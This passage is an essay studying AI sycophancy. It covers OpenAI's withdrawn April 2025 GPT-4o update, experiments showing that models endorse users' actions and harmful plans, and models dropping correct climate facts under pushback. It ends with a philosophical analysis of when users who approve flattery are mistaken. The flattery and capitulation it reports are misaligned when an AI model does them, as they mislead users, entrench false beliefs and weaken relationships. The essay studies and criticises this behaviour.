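Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked good when tested separately. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, probably made the shift larger.

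OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but a small change in them could be enough to make agreement score higher than correction. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs ratings score it two points below. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the total, the correction still scores 0.1 points higher. At 40%, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher.

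Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, began withdrawing it on 28 April, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

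OpenAI did not keep the update, though it would have counted as an improvement if user approval were the only standard. The company wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which implies that an answer can get a thumbs-up without being good. But its account doesn't show whether the users who liked the update mistook flattery for honest assessment or simply enjoyed being flattered.

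### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often models take a user's side and how this affects the user. They first gave 11 models about 11,600 requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts, and statements of harmful plans, and measured how often the models endorsed what the person had done or proposed to do. They found that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

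The figure almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On the advice questions, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and the average difference was 48, so the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, more than double the human rate. A 48% increase would have brought the rate to only 58%. The second set consisted of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0%, and no percentage increase can be calculated from zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful plans. The headline figure seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the 47 is the models' own rate, with no human rate subtracted.

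The rates for advice and harmful plans also count only replies that took a side. The typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful plans. It endorsed 47% of those 1,432 plans, so it openly endorsed about a tenth of all the harmful plans.

The Decoder reports an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

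Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared an agreeable AI reply with a disapproving one. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum where forum users had found the poster at fault. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

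| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled "AI" or "human" | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures show how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeable reply than after the disapproving one. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. In it, 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the agreeable one. People still rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable model's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

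These experiments were large and their results consistent, but they had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of each difference came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some of the agreement may have been deserved.

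The outcome is also hard for a Humean to assess, because "I was in the right" is partly a judgement about what matters, which on Hume's view can't be false. But people usually reach such a judgement through beliefs about what happened and how the other person felt, and those beliefs can be false. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they probably left some false beliefs uncorrected. Someone who wants to keep a friend, but doesn't apologise because a chatbot's reply convinced them there was no need, has made an instrumental error if keeping the friend required an apology.

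### Correct until someone objects

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers at least some of the time, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026) that accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

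Of the cases in which a model gave up a correct answer, about eight in ten came at the first sign of disagreement. Models that gave way seldom needed fabricated evidence to persuade them. A user who merely disagrees gives the model no new information about the climate. If models had mostly held out until they saw the fabricated evidence, one could have called them gullible rather than sycophantic.

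*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) describes a test in which six models from 2024 and 2025 were asked whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. On average, the models gave up a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and a wrong one in only 6.1%. These figures aren't quite consistent with the reported 6.3-point fall in accuracy, since the changes should have lowered it by about 13 points. The models' initial answers were also barely better than chance, so low confidence in them may have been justified for some models.

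Sycophancy appears to be less common in ordinary conversations. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These results don't conflict with those of the climate researchers, who applied pressure deliberately, because they describe everyday use. The high rate for spirituality is worrying because that is where the user is least likely to come across a fact that settles the question.

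MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that context from earlier conversation made four of the five models in a study more agreeable, and that a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. OpenAI had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

This matters most for people with delusions. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) describes cases that cluster around messianic revelations, the belief that the AI is sentient, and intense romantic attachment to it. Some of these people had no earlier psychiatric history. A model that rejects a delusion when first asked about it may still go along with it after weeks of talk, just as the models questioned about climate dropped facts they had just stated correctly. A single question can't detect this, so researchers have begun testing models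 in longer conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives each model 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm. Because all 18 reported harm, the histories can't show how common it is, but they are far more realistic than one-line questions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 conversations of 20 turns, some of them in the ordinary chat window, which researchers almost never use for testing.

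### Four people and a birthday dinner

All of these tests measure whether a model agrees with something false. Whether the person who approves of the agreement has made a mistake depends on what they wanted.

Suppose Nadia, Tom, Ines and Oskar each gave a birthday dinner on a Friday, and each one's sister didn't come. Each pastes the invitation, which says Saturday, into a chatbot. The chatbot offers two replies. One says the sister was thoughtless, and the other points out that the invitation gave the wrong day. All four choose the first reply.

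Nadia wants to know why her sister didn't come. She thinks the invitation gave the right day and believes the first reply is accurate. Tom also thinks the invitation gave the right day, but he wants to be in the right, and he likes the reply because it seems to show that he is. Ines has noticed the wrong day and says so. She asks the chatbot to take her side anyway, because she has had a miserable evening and wants comfort. Oskar hasn't noticed the wrong day, but he would still prefer the reply that takes his side if someone pointed it out.

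| Standard | Nadia | Tom | Ines | Oskar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Not mistaken | Not mistaken | Not mistaken | Not mistaken |
| Humean view | Factual error | Factual error | No error, unless she misjudges the effects | No error, unless he misjudges the effects |
| Informed desire | Mistaken | Mistaken | Depends on effects she may not foresee | Not mistaken if his wish would survive all the relevant facts |
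| Objective value | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken if truth is worth more than an evening's comfort | Mistaken if truth is worth having for its own sake |
| Role of an assistant | Mistaken | Mistaken | Acceptable if comforting people is part of the role | Mistaken |

Nadia's case is the simplest. She would reverse her rating if she looked at the invitation again, just as the raters in the reading experiment would have reversed theirs with time to check the quotations.

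Tom is wrong about the day, and he is also wrong to believe that the model's agreement is good evidence. Suppose the model agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong. If Tom was 50% confident that he was right, the model's agreement should raise his confidence only to 53%. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have made the second mistake, since they often called the agreeable model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, participants who thought the adviser was more objective were also more swayed by it.

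Correcting Tom's beliefs would not necessarily make him rate the replies as Nadia does. He would lose his reason for liking the first reply, but he might not come to like the second, which tells him that the mistake was his. Although his rating clearly involves an error, a developer who reversed it would be guessing what he would have preferred without that error.

Ines believes nothing false about the invitation or the reply, so on the Humean view she is entitled to her comfort. She could still be wrong about the effects of the flattery. If she wants to make up with her sister and assumes that an evening of flattery won't make that harder, the experiments on quarrels give her some reason to worry. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* quotes a remark that users know these models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred. It remains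 open whether flattery has the same effect on someone who asked for it and knows that it is flattery.

Ines might also have preferred a third reply to both of these. The chatbot could have said that it hurts to look at an empty chair on your birthday, which is comforting and true. Her choice shows only that she preferred false comfort to a correction she didn't need.

Oskar is the hardest case, because he has the same false belief as Nadia and gives the same rating. But his belief does not affect his rating, so the rating is not an error under the working test. The same was true of the reader who mistook a fifteen-line poem for a sonnet but would have liked it anyway. An objectivist will say that Oskar is wrong to care so little about the truth. A Humean can reply that his sister may suffer for it, but that he has not misjudged his own ends. This verdict depends on Oskar being indifferent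 to accuracy. If he wanted an accurate account all along and would defend the first reply only out of pride, his rating is mistaken on Hubin's version of the view.

### Whether the preference survives the facts

Researchers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether it came from Nadia or Oskar. As with the silent log, they could find out by showing people what the agreeable reply got wrong and asking them to choose again. To identify people like Tom, they would tell another group only that the model takes almost everyone's side.

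Cheng and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment where they told some people that a reply came from an AI model and others that it came from a human. People trusted the "AI" reply less and rated it lower, but replies that agreed with them changed their view of the conflict just as much. However, knowing that an adviser is a machine is different from knowing that it is a flatterer. HRExaminer's *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall* describes a theoretical model in which warning users about sycophancy failed to protect them, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about how people react. A warning might also change which reply people prefer without protecting their judgement, or the other way round.

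In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick used a thought experiment to test whether people want reality or only its appearance. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and believed it was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine instead that their present life was the simulation and that they could leave it for reality. About half chose to stay. They may have preferred the life they knew, but the result is still a reason not to assume that everyone who approves of a pleasant falsehood would give it up on learning the truth.

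Someone who plugs into the machine has no false belief when choosing to, but acquires many afterwards. Something similar could happen to Ines. If she asks for comfort every evening, she may come to believe that her sister really was thoughtless, and her approval may come to depend on that belief. A habit that began as a harmless indulgence would then be causing factual errors. Cheng and colleagues saw participants' certainty rise after one conversation, which makes this plausible, though those participants had not asked for comfort.

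Shapira and colleagues' penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, so it would discourage the model from agreeing with Nadia, Tom and Oskar but leave it free to comfort Ines, who has admitted that she got the day wrong. This seems right for Nadia and Tom, but it overrides a wish of Oskar's that involves no mistake on the Humean view. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Oskar could ask the chatbot to take his side, as Ines did. If he doesn't, the model has to treat him as either a Nadia or an Oskar, and the sensible choice depends partly on how many users of each kind there are, which their ratings don't show.
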